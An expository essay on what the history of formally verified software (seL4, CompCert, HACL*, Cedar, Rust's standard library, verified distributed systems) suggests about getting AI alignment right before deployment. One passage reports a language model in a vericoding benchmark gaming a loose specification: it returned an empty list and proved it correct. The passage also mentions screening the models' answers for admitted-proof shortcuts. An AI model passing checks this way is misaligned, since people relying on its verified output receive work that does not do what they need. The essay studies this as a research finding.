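# What the history of verified software says about getting alignment right before deployment

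## What a proof about a program does and does not say

Formal verification means proving, with a machine checking each step, that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Most software is never verified. Programmers test it on some inputs, release it, and repair what breaks. Over the past two decades, though, teams have proved substantial programs correct, including operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and distributed systems, and other people have since used, tested and attacked those programs. Verified software is therefore one of the few fields in which engineers tried to remove whole classes of error before release and outsiders can count the errors that remained. Researchers who disagree about whether an AI system must be safe before its first deployment have reason to study that record, but interpreting it requires some care about what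 a proof covers.

A single line of C illustrates the difference between testing and proof. *seL4*, a paper by a team at the Australian research centre NICTA about its proof of the operating-system kernel of the same name, gives the line `if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and one with x = 8 and y = 16, run every part of the line and take both branches without error. The line still divides by zero when x is 0 and y is −1, or when x is −1 and y is 0. A careful tester would think of those inputs. In a program of ten thousand lines, no tester can be sure of having thought of every input that causes a failure, whereas a proof covers all inputs.

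A proof about a program shows that the implementation, which is the code itself, meets the specification, which is a precise written statement of what the program must do. For a single function, the specification usually has two parts, a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output. Logicians write the claim about a program C as the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, which means that whenever the input satisfies P and C finishes, the output satisfies Q. *VerusEval* (2026), a study of specifications written by language models, points out that if no input satisfies P, or if every output satisfies Q, then any program satisfies the triple, and proving it shows nothing about C.

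People write specifications and proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or F*. Some of these need a person to guide the argument, while verifiers such as Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for most of the steps. In the classic design, a small core called the proof checker accepts or rejects the finished proof, and the result does not depend on how the proof was found.

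### Sorting a list

A first attempt at specifying a function that sorts a list of numbers might require that each number in the output be no larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no neighbouring pair out of order. Any proof assistant will rightly accept a proof that the program meets the specification. *Week 9*, a chapter of a course on Lean, uses this program as a warning.

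The specification lacks a link between output and input. Requiring the two lists to contain the same numbers is still too loose. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial on verifying the Quicksort algorithm, starts with a deliberately weak specification that lets the program keep only one copy of a repeated number, so [2, 1, 2] could come back as [1, 2]. The specification should instead require the output to be a permutation of the input, with the same elements, each appearing the same number of times. *Sort*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations, defines a function f as a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list, f returns a sorted permutation of that list.

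For plain numbers, these two clauses allow exactly one correct output per input. But if the items are invoices sorted by date, many users will expect invoices with the same date to stay in their original order, and the clauses don't require that. This property, called stability, needs its own theorem, which *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) proves for one family of sorting programs. The clauses don't limit running time either. A program that tried every rearrangement of its input until it found a sorted one would satisfy both, though for twenty items it might have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. The textbook chapter proves nothing about time or memory. *natural mergesort in Data.List*, a message to a Haskell mailing list, describes a proof in Isabelle that Haskell's standard sorting function is correct and stable, and a proof some years later that it needs at most n + n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons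 for a list of n items, or 120 for twenty items. The later proof also required slight changes to three of the program's helper functions.

Programs that exploit a loose specification turn up outside the classroom too. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and had them write both the code and the proof. One task called for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The specification required that a number x be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. One model returned the empty list and proved it correct. If the input contains 5, then "5 is in the result" is false, and so is "5 is in the input and occurs once in the result", because 5 occurs there zero times. Two false statements are equivalent, so the empty list meets the requirement. The researchers checked a random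 sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations of their originals.

Verification gives no warning of such a gap. As *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write specifications, explains, a verifier like Dafny checks that everything the program does falls within the specification. It does not check how much else the specification would allow. A postcondition that is too strong usually gives itself away, since correct code then fails to verify. One that is too weak lets wrong code through along with the right. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), another test of specifications by AI models, has a compact case: the model had to state that paired numbers share no common factor, wrote instead that they are not both even, and so accepted the pair 3 and 6. (The literature has technical names for the two failings, soundness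 and completeness, but *VerusEval* and *SpecRL* attach them the opposite way round, so "too weak" and "too strong" are safer.)

As Princeton's *Sort*, an earlier edition of the same textbook chapter, tells students, "you can't prove that you have the right specification". The chapter therefore defines "sorted" twice, once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing any two positions, and proves that the definitions agree. That proof would catch a mistake in either definition, but it would not rule out a program that always returns the empty list, because neither definition mentions the input.

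### Binary search and the largest integer

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. The program keeps two bounds, low and high, and computes the midpoint as (low + high)/2, rounded down. The usual proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that if the value is in the array, it lies between low and high. Each pass preserves the invariant and shrinks the range, so the loop ends either with the value found or with nothing left to search.

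Binary search is easy to get wrong. *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) recounts that when Jon Bentley set it as an exercise for professional programmers, about 90% of them still had bugs in their code after half an hour of testing and fixing. Bentley published a version with a proof in his book *Programming Pearls*, and he also tested it. Two decades later, *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006), a post on Google's research blog, reported that Bentley's program had a bug and that Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had the same one.

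The fault is in computing the midpoint as (low + high)/2. A signed 32-bit integer can be no larger than 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,400,000,000, both fit, and so does their midpoint, 1,300,000,000, but their sum, 2,600,000,000, does not. In Java the sum wraps round to −1,694,967,296, half of that is −847,483,648, and the program stops with an error when it tries to read an array at that negative position. In C the result is unpredictable. The repair is to compute low + (high − low)/2, which is mathematically equal but never leaves the permitted range.

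Bentley's hand proof was sound for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but a computer's integers have one. Bertrand Meyer notes in Communications of the ACM that Bentley partly anticipated this problem, since he called his proof unfinished by some standards and asked how one would show that the program was free of errors such as word overflow. The assumption that integers are unbounded did little harm for a long time, because the bug needs an array of roughly a billion elements. Bloch remarks that such arrays were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006, so the assumption became dangerous without any change to the line of code.

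A machine-checked proof can repeat the mistake if its integers are unbounded too, as Dafny's are by default. To address this, Dasdan requires the array's length to fit in 32 bits and makes Dafny prove, on each pass, that low + (high − low)/2 does not exceed the 32-bit limit. But this check bounds only the finished midpoint, which is the same under the old formula when integers are unbounded, so the faulty version would pass too. The overflow is in the intermediate sum, and the verifier catches it only if someone bounds that sum or if the tool models machine integers throughout, as Verus does. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the extra work this requires is one reason the AI models they tested solved 44% of the Verus tasks and 82% of the Dafny ones.

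### From an abstract specification to running code

The specification for a sort or a search fits in two lines. For a larger system, teams often use a refinement proof. They write an abstract specification, which describes what the system does but not how it does it, and then prove that every step the code can take matches a step the abstract specification allows. In the seL4 kernel, for example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread (a strand of a running program) that is ready. A more detailed specification below it requires the scheduler to choose by priority, with threads of equal priority taking turns. The C code implements this with queues and pointers.

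To connect two of these levels, the team defines a relation R that pairs concrete states with abstract ones, such as a linked list in memory with the set of threads it stands for. Whenever R pairs a concrete state s with an abstract state σ, and the code can move from s to a new state s′, the team must show that the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. Once they have shown this for every kind of step, the correspondence holds for runs of any length, because each step ends in a pair of states from which the next can start. Refinements also chain, so if the C code refines the detailed specification and the detailed specification refines the abstract one, the C code refines the abstract one. This establishes functional correctness, the property that a program's behaviour always matches its specification. Any Hoare triple later proved about the abstract description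 then holds for the code as well.

The chain stops somewhere. In its original form the seL4 proof took for granted the C compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and some 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. The verification boundary is the line between code that the proofs cover and code that people merely trust. Outside it there is often interface code, which connects a verified part to the network, the disk or the operating system. Everything a proof assumes without proving it makes up the trusted computing base: the specification, the compiler, the hardware, the proof checker. (Security engineers, including the seL4 team, use the term more narrowly, for the part of a system that can bypass its security.)

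Further work can shrink this base. *The Proof*, a later account by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports that the proof had by then been extended to the binary code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. The group concedes that some assumptions about the physical world always remain. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, for example, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

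### Three ways a verified system can fail

A verified system comes with a proof that if the assumptions A hold, the program satisfies the specification S. This leaves three ways for the system to fail its users.

The program may satisfy S even though people needed something else. This is a specification gap, and the empty list is the plainest example. Trustworthy Systems warn that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Even working out what a proof has stated can take a lot of effort. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of security proofs, that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

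Or one of the assumptions in A may be false, as with Bentley's integers. A bug in unverified interface code is another example, since the proof assumes that code is correct. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of row-hammer, an attack that flips bits in one row of memory by rapidly accessing the rows next to it. In formal models of computers, a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. A row-hammer attack on a verified system makes the machine depart from the model, but it doesn't refute the proof, which is about the model and is still valid.

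The remaining possibility is that the conditional statement is false and the tools accepted it anyway. A checker that accepts one false theorem can in principle accept them all, because anything follows from a contradiction. Designers therefore keep the checker small. The seL4 team estimated that an independent checker would take a few hundred lines of code, and Trustworthy Systems advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions first. Dafny's users must instead trust a large automatic solver. People can also deliberately tell the tools to accept an obligation without checking it. This is called an admitted proof, and Lean's keyword for it is `sorry`. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen the models' answers for such shortcuts before counting them as successes.

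### The alignment dispute and two kinds of iteration

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Some people argue that developers must get alignment right before they deploy a sufficiently capable system, because its first serious mistake could be an unrecoverable failure, meaning that no one could then correct the system or undo the harm. Others argue that nobody can foresee or write down enough in advance, so developers can reach alignment only through repeated trials, learning from real failures what to fix.

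Much depends on whether faults are found and fixed before release, while the system is still held back, or afterward, once people depend on it. The overflow in Java's binary search was fixed after release. The bug sat in the library for about nine years until it broke someone's program and was reported to Sun, the company behind Java. In 2008 Bloch also had to correct the repair he had proposed for C, because it still added two signed numbers first, and the C standard leaves the result undefined if that sum overflows. The long delay and the second correction were tolerable because programmers could replace the faulty line.

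The seL4 team did much of its iterating before release. Its developers wrote prototypes of the kernel in Haskell, its proof specialists imported each one into Isabelle, and the two groups repeated this process until the design, prototype and formal model agreed. Some people in the field think this process matters more than the final theorem. Murray and van Oorschot quote the systems researcher Jonathan Shapiro as saying that robust code comes mostly from having to understand the problem rigorously.

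Many revisions during a verification project are therefore not evidence that engineers must learn from failures in use. A patch after release also doesn't show that the fault was impossible to find earlier. Testers in the 1980s had little chance of finding the binary-search bug because they had no arrays of a billion elements, but anyone who had pursued Bentley's question about word overflow could have found it by working through the arithmetic on paper.

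## Bugs that verification projects found or ruled out

The proof that the seL4 team finished in 2009 covered about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports 160 bugs in the C code. Sixteen turned up before verification of the C had started in earnest, while students were running the kernel in internal projects and engineers were adapting it to Intel-type processors. The other 144 turned up during the verification.

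The nine-to-one ratio probably overstates the advantage of proof over testing. The early use came before the proof and was light, and nobody tested the unverified code as thoroughly as the proof engineers later examined it. A long test campaign would presumably have caught some of the 144 bugs.

The team found the 144 bugs while checking the C code against a detailed specification, function by function. *seL4* reports that most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or changes to the specification that a programmer had carried into only some parts of the code. On ARM processors, for example, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is active. Most of the kernel tested for 255, but one place tested for zero. None of these bugs came from a flawed algorithm, but many could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

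### Design errors and the fast path

The algorithms were mostly correct by then because an earlier stage of the proof had exposed their flaws. In that stage, the team compared the abstract specification with the detailed one, which it generated from the Haskell prototype. This led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one. About half of the changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest only made the proof easier. The figure of 160 for the C code excludes these roughly 250 bug-related changes.

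Some of the design errors were missing checks on input from user programs. In other cases, an operation had a side effect halfway through that broke a property the rest of the kernel relied on, or the designers had assumed too much about the kernel's state at some point. Only 200 of the changes were to the detailed specification, so at least 50 or so of the bug-related ones must have been to the abstract specification, which was supposed to define correct behaviour. The proof therefore helped to debug the abstract specification too, though only where the prototype disagreed with it.

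The prototype had already run real user programs on a simulated machine, but the team still found a surprising number of typos in it during the proof. This led them to suspect that ordinary testing misses many simple faults as well as subtle ones.

A later case is closer to a controlled comparison because it involves one piece of code before and after verification. Programs on a microkernel like seL4 constantly send each other messages, so the team wrote a hand-optimised route, the fast path, for the most common case, in which the receiver is already waiting, the message fits in the processor's registers, and no access rights travel with it. All other messages take the ordinary route. The 2009 paper reported that the fast path took 224 processor cycles per message and noted that the proof did not yet cover it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and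 colleagues, 2014) reports that verification uncovered a small number of defects in corner cases. Fixing them required extra checks on the arguments, which raised the time to 259 cycles, and further optimisation brought it down to 227.

The team that wrote the fast path had spent years designing code for verification, and its two main functions total only 287 lines, but the code still contained bugs. Part of the speed reported in 2009 also came from omitting checks that the code needed.

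Other later proofs revealed little wrong with the code. When the team proved that seL4 can keep one program's information from another, it found many channels through which information could leak, some of which surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. Klein and colleagues count these as conditions on how users must set up the system. Only the scheduler needed a substantial change.

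### Errors that the proof excludes

To prove that the C code refines its specification, the team also had to prove that the code never "fails", and it defined failure broadly. A deliberate halt by the kernel counts, as does any access to an invalid address or any violation of the C standard. Whole classes of common error therefore disappear as a by-product of the main theorem. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies*, a page by the organisation that now looks after the kernel, lists these:

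- buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, a classic way to inject malicious code
- null-pointer dereferences, in which a program follows an address that leads nowhere, which usually crashes an operating system
- pointers to the wrong type of data
- memory leaks, and the more dangerous release of memory that is still in use
- arithmetic overflows, and exceptions such as division by zero
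- undefined behaviour, meaning operations for which the C standard prescribes no result.

According to the 2009 paper, the proof also rules out infinite loops inside the kernel and attacks that rely on malformed arguments to system calls. A call could still be slow, since the theorem sets no time limit. The paper also reports that "implementation bug fixes", otherwise a frequent kind of code change, no longer occur after verification.

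All this holds only if the proof's assumptions are true, and only for verified configurations of seL4. A configuration is the kernel built for a particular processor with a particular set of options, and many configurations have no proof.

### seL4 in use

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in seL4's verified code since 2009, despite more than 15 years of testing, use and deployment. Gernot Heiser, who co-wrote the original paper, mentions several uses of the kernel in his 2026 magazine article *seL4*, including autonomous aircraft, an aircraft-to-ground communication system and, since 2024, electric cars made by NIO. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people to steal a drone that ran seL4, and no one compromised the system.

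The unverified parts of seL4 have done less well than the verified code. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that people have found small defects in all of them, even in verified configurations: the assumptions about hardware and the compiler, and the code that starts the kernel. Klein and colleagues report that the verified kernel crashed when they first built it with CompCert, a compiler that has its own correctness proof. The scripts that link the program had relied on behavior that GCC, the usual compiler, provides but the C standard does not guarantee.

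Unverified configurations have had more serious bugs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer dereference that let a user program crash the kernel on Arm machines that combined several processor cores with support for virtual machines. This kind of error is on the list above, but the configuration had no proof. Indan Zupancic remarked on the seL4 mailing list that verification would otherwise have found it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed another crash, this time in virtual-machine support on Intel-type processors, that had been there since version 4.0.0. The worst of these flaws became known in 2026 and was also in virtual-machine support on Intel-type processors. It let a malicious virtual machine, working with the program that manages it, run any code it chose with the kernel's full privileges.

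The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed that hole and two flaws that did affect verified configurations. The first involved the cache, the small fast memory where a processor keeps copies of data. A program could ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped. On some 32-bit Arm configurations the kernel did not check for this, so the processor raised a fault and the whole system crashed. Every earlier version had this flaw. The second let one program overwrite a register value belonging to another when the kernel switched between them. The proof caught neither flaw because it assumes that cache maintenance and context switching are correct.

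The seL4 Foundation rated the cache flaw critical, so not every defect in this group was small. Exploiting it required particular access rights, which two common frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give to components. Still, the 2009 paper said that the kernel could never crash "as long as our assumptions hold", and this flaw caused a crash in a verified configuration that did not contradict the theorem.

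Proof engineers continue to find bugs as they extend the proofs. They found a number of the issues fixed in the July 2026 release while working on new proofs for a version of the kernel that supports mixed real-time workloads. Later in 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers audited the unproved parts of verified configurations and fixed faults in unverified ones, and they thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

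The zero-bugs claim in the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* covers only deviations from the specification, not everything an ordinary user would call a bug.

### HACL*

The record is similar for HACL*, a library of cryptographic routines whose code has gone into Firefox and Linux. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who helped to build it, reviews nine years of use in a blog post, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). The team wrote and verified 245,000 lines in F*, from which its tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. The library also includes about 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs, which are interface code.

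Twice, the team found errors in the specifications themselves and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, for example in code that handles endianness (the order in which a machine stores the bytes of a number). These bugs tended to appear on kinds of machine that the project's automatic tests did not cover. Bhargavan does not say how many there were, so readers cannot calculate a rate. But the stubs, which are only a little over 1% of the size of the generated code, produced more of the reported bugs than all the rest.

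He also writes that large verified components, in this and other projects, "have remained bug-free". Whether that is true of HACL* depends on whether the two specification errors count as bugs. The code matched its specification both times, so a verifier would not call it buggy, but a user who needed the standard algorithm might, since the team had to change the code.

By February 2026, several bugs had turned up in Libcrux, a newer Rust library that reuses HACL* code. One was in an unverified wrapper around HACL* routines. Another, which Bhargavan says he introduced, was in a substitute for a processor-specific operation. The modern machines he tested on never ran that code.

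### The Rust standard library

Bug counts from a new kernel are little help in predicting what proof would find in old, heavily tested code. A campaign to verify code of that kind, in parts of Rust's standard library, began in November 2024. Rust's compiler normally prevents memory errors, but programmers can mark code as `unsafe` to use operations that the compiler cannot check. The library has about 7,500 unsafe functions. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers and research teams competed for cash rewards by proving parts of the library safe.

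Manual proofs progressed slowly, so the organisers built a tool that writes the set-up for a proof automatically. Each set-up calls a function with symbolic inputs, which stand for all possible values at once. A model checker (a program that explores every path the code can take) then looks for memory errors and some other kinds of undefined behaviour. The tool generated set-ups for 16,748 of the library's about 34,000 functions, and 11,970 of those passed.

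The campaign found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. The proofs did expose functions missing the `unsafe` label, wrong comments about the conditions for safe use, and wrong documentation of when a function stops with an error. Researchers also found some wrong results from operations that shift the bits of several numbers at once, but they found these by random testing.

Cook and colleagues credit the absence of vulnerabilities to Rust's existing tests, and especially to Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks for undefined behaviour. That is plausible, since Miri had already found dozens of bugs in the library. Yet by their own count, developers reported more than 74 soundness bugs over three years, or about two a month, so there were still bugs to find. The proofs mostly covered easier code. Of the 11,970 functions that passed, 10,194 were ordinary safe functions and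 only 806 were unsafe. The tool skipped more than 9,000 functions because they work on many types of data, and its checker cannot detect data races, in which two threads access the same memory at once. Nobody has yet submitted an acceptable proof for the library's basic concurrency types.

These proofs also established a much weaker property than seL4's. They mostly show that a function will not corrupt memory, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. A check for memory safety would have missed a bug like the comparison with zero instead of 255 if the bug had made the kernel do the wrong thing without corrupting memory.

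### Cedar

Amazon's engineers counted the bugs that each method found when they built Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. When a user tries to delete a file, for example, the application sends the request to Cedar's engine, which allows or denies it. A bug in the engine could give the wrong person access. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the engineers decided against verifying the production code, about 15,700 lines of Rust. They wrote a model of its main parts in Lean, roughly a tenth of the size, and proved properties of the model, such as that one applicable "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule.

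The team uses differential testing to check the product against the model. It feeds millions of random inputs to both, and any disagreement means that one of them is wrong. Where no model exists, as for the parser that reads policies, the team uses property-based testing, which checks a general rule on random inputs. For example, printing a policy and reading it back should give the same policy. The bug counts by method and component were as follows.

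| Method | Validator (checks policies for type errors) | Evaluator and authorizer (decide requests) | Parser and formatter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the model | 4 | 0 | no model | 4 |
| Differential testing | 4 | 6 | no model | 10 |
| Property-based testing | 3 | not used | 8 | 11 |

Testing found 21 bugs and proof found four, but the two methods mostly examined different things. The proofs covered the model, while the tests ran the Rust code, including parts that had no model. Where the methods overlapped, the order of work affected the counts. Three of the validator bugs let policies that could cause type errors pass the check. Testing found them while the team was still trying to prove that this could not happen. If the proof had been finished first, it might have exposed them instead.

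One of the four bugs that proof found would probably have escaped testing. Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it always finishes, and while writing that proof the team discovered that the validator could run forever on certain inputs, which random testing had almost no chance of generating. Disselkoen and colleagues list eight other bugs that their tests missed. One was a mistake in how the Rust evaluator implemented `in`, the operation that decides whether, for example, a user belongs to a group. No proof about the model could have revealed that mistake, because it was in the product.

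Some disagreements between the model and the Rust code came from an unclear requirement. An early version of Cedar could report the length of text, and the two gave different answers because one counted bytes and the other characters, or something close to that. The letter é can be one character on the screen, two code points and three bytes. The engineers dropped the feature because they decided it would confuse users.

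Before making Cedar's source code public, the team had fixed 17 of the 21 bugs that testing found. According to a case study on Lean's website, Amazon now releases a new version only if the model, the proofs and the differential tests are up to date.

### How far to trust a project's own count

The people who compiled these records have a stake in them. The seL4 Foundation exists to promote the kernel, and its *Fact Sheet* advertises "0 violations of verified properties". Bhargavan's company maintains the libraries he writes about. Amazon employees wrote most of the Cedar paper and most of the paper on the Rust library. Their unfavourable reports therefore deserve more weight than their favourable ones. There are quite a few unfavourable reports, including a critical crash in a verified configuration, a bug its author admits to, and a list of bugs that the tests missed. The code and proofs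 of seL4 are also public, so anyone who found a violation could publish it.

Even an honest count of zero defects in verified code depends partly on how "defect" is defined. A crash like the one in cache maintenance is correctly recorded as a failed assumption, not as a defect in verified code, so the count doesn't measure how often the whole system fails. For the unverified configurations of seL4, the Foundation says only that defects are less dense than in normal software, and gives no figure.

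The counts also leave out every bug that a design decision prevented. The seL4 team simplified verification by confining its proof to a single core and running the kernel with interrupts mostly switched off. It left device drivers to ordinary programs, as kernels of the same family traditionally do. It also left decisions about memory allocation to programs outside the kernel, mainly to get precise guarantees about memory use, though this helped the proof as well. These decisions prevented many bugs that are common in other kernels. Some of the credit belongs to keeping the kernel small and simple, which a team could do without proving anything. Some of the risk also moved outside the kernel. As the 2009 paper acknowledges, a program that allocates memory is still part of the trusted computing base when it runs there, and a bug in it would not appear in the kernel's record.

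## What outsiders found when they tested verified systems

Developers who count the bugs in their own systems decide how hard to look and what counts as a bug. Several researchers have made those decisions independently by testing verified systems they did not build: a compiler, three distributed systems, and a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct. All of them found bugs and determined whether each one was inside or outside the verified part of the system.

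### Random programs and a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. When it translates wrongly, a correct program misbehaves, and the programmer will probably look for the mistake in the source code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe three years of looking for such errors with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. This is a form of fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail.

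Nobody knows in advance what a random program ought to print, so the researchers used differential testing, which Amazon's engineers later applied to Cedar. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared the checksums they printed. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. The method works only if each program has a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding both. It analyses each fragment of code as it generates it, discards unsafe ones, and wraps risky arithmetic in run-time checks.

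The team tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for at least one. The five commercial compilers each did both within a few hours of testing. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reports their top priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes the bug.

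One of the 11 was CompCert, a C compiler written and proved correct mostly in Rocq. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), its theorem is roughly that if CompCert successfully compiles a program with no undefined behaviour, the assembly code behaves as the source code specifies. Csmith still found a program that CompCert 1.6 compiled wrongly. The program centred on a function that returned the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. In C, `1 && x` is a signed integer equal to 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the function should return 1. The compiled code returned 0, as an unsigned comparison would, because −1 then becomes 4,294,967,295. This bug and five others like it were in the unverified front end, which reads the source text and works out the types before the verified part of the compiler runs.

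The team also found a gap in a specification. CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction to move the stack pointer by 44,432 bytes, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, which limits the move to 32,768 bytes. CompCert's formal model of the processor left out this limit. The model's documentation, CompCert's *Module Asm*, notes the omission and explains that CompCert relies on the assembler, a separate program that runs afterwards, to reject any number that is too large. The assembler did reject this one, so nobody got a faulty program.

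Csmith mainly tests a compiler's middle end, the stage that rewrites a program to make it faster. Of the bugs the team found, 49 in GCC and 75 in LLVM were in that stage. The team found none in CompCert's middle end, which is verified. They tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six CPU-years (the work of one processor running for six years) and never found it generating wrong code.

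CompCert is smaller than GCC and supports less of C, which might partly explain this. But simplicity alone is not enough, since Yang and colleagues describe TCC, a compiler so simple that it does not optimise across statements, as much buggier than GCC or LLVM. Csmith's coverage is a more serious limit. At the time it generated no strings, floating-point numbers, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation, so six CPU-years of clean runs are little evidence of how CompCert handled those.

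An unverified compiler can also get through a fuzzing run without errors. In *claude c compiler*, Regehr, who co-wrote the Csmith study, reports testing CCC, a recent compiler without a correctness proof, and having an AI coding tool fix each bug as he found it. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 tests with one fuzzer found no wrong code, and neither did a similar run with Csmith. Alastair Donaldson, who moved from formal methods to fuzzing, writes that the number of bugs a campaign finds depends partly on how much earlier campaigns have hardened the program (Donaldson 2026). CompCert's middle end, by contrast, needed no such fixes, and it was tested for far longer than a night.

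### CompCert since 2011

Other researchers continued to test CompCert with different methods. One, equivalence modulo inputs, changes parts of a program that do not run for a given input and checks that the output stays the same. According to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019), intensive testing with this method and with Csmith had still found no bugs in the verified parts.

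*Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing* (2016) describes a less random approach. It takes a small existing program, removes the variable names, and tries every essentially different way of putting variables back. In about three weeks, this produced 29 reports of programs that crashed CompCert. The developers confirmed all 29 and had fixed 25 by the time of the paper. In one example, a function took an argument whose structure type was never defined in the file, and CompCert failed an internal check instead of rejecting the file with an error message. Such a crash is a nuisance, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when compilation succeeds.

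CompCert also had bugs that produced wrong code. Monniaux and Boulmé, who work on a derived version of the compiler, reviewed the known bugs and concluded that none were in verified parts. Most were in the last stage of the back end, where unverified code expands and prints the assembly instructions. On four types of processor, for example, a wrong test of whether two registers were the same could make CompCert generate incorrect code for copying a block of memory. The result compiled, assembled and linked without any error message. CompCert also printed some rarely used instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third with their arguments in the wrong order. For such bugs, Monniaux and Boulmé recommend ordinary testing that systematically covers every case.

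They also describe errors that had not yet done any harm. Some instructions in CompCert's model stand for a short sequence of real ones that overwrite certain registers. The specification has to list those registers, and on three types of processor the lists were incomplete. No wrong code resulted, because CompCert never kept anything lasting in the unlisted registers. But if a developer had added a common optimisation, which leaves the return address in its register in functions that call no other function, the compiler would have produced wrong code on two of those processors even though every proof would have gone through.

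"No bugs in the verified parts" also depends on what the theorem covers. Until version 2.7, CompCert's proof assumed that it compiled the whole program as a single module, but real C projects compile many files separately and then link them. While extending the proof to separate compilation, researchers found a two-file program that printed 2 instead of 0 when compiled with CompCert 2.4. One of the optimisations relied on an analysis of read-only memory that was sound only for a single module. The old theorem was still true, but it did not cover how many users compiled their programs.

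Bugs continue to appear in the same places. AbsInt's notes for the February 2026 release, *CompCert 3.17*, list fixes to how the compiler converts values in `switch` statements, evaluates constants, and handles addressing on 64-bit Arm processors. The first is a type-conversion error in the front end, like the first bug Csmith found 15 years earlier. After that earlier bug, the main developer extended the proof to cover many of C's implicit conversions, partly in response to Csmith's reports. These bugs have not put off cautious users. According to the CompCert project, the compiler qualified in March 2026 for use on flight-computer software for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

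### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages. Often each computer holds a copy of the same data, so that the service survives if one crashes. The protocols that keep these copies in agreement when messages go missing and machines restart are notoriously hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three implementations that had machine-checked proofs. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, make a group of servers act like a single one. IronFleet uses a protocol called MultiPaxos, and Verdi uses one called Raft. The third, Chapar, stores values under keys and is designed to provide causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause.

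The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of work. They read the code and the specifications, and wrote a fuzzer that made the network and the file system misbehave in ways the operating system permits. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also looked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They searched specifically for protocol errors and did not study the operating system or the hardware.

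| System | Interface code | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |

None of the 16 was a mistake in a protocol. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its interface code.

A duplicated packet was enough to break Chapar's consistency guarantee. Suppose client A stores the value "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers a second copy of A's first message to the server that client C uses. Before a server applies an update, it checks that it has already applied everything the update depends on. The old message passes this check because its dependencies have already been applied, so the server overwrites "Request" with "NA". Client C then reads "Reply" under the second key but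 "NA" under the first, so it sees the reply but not the request.

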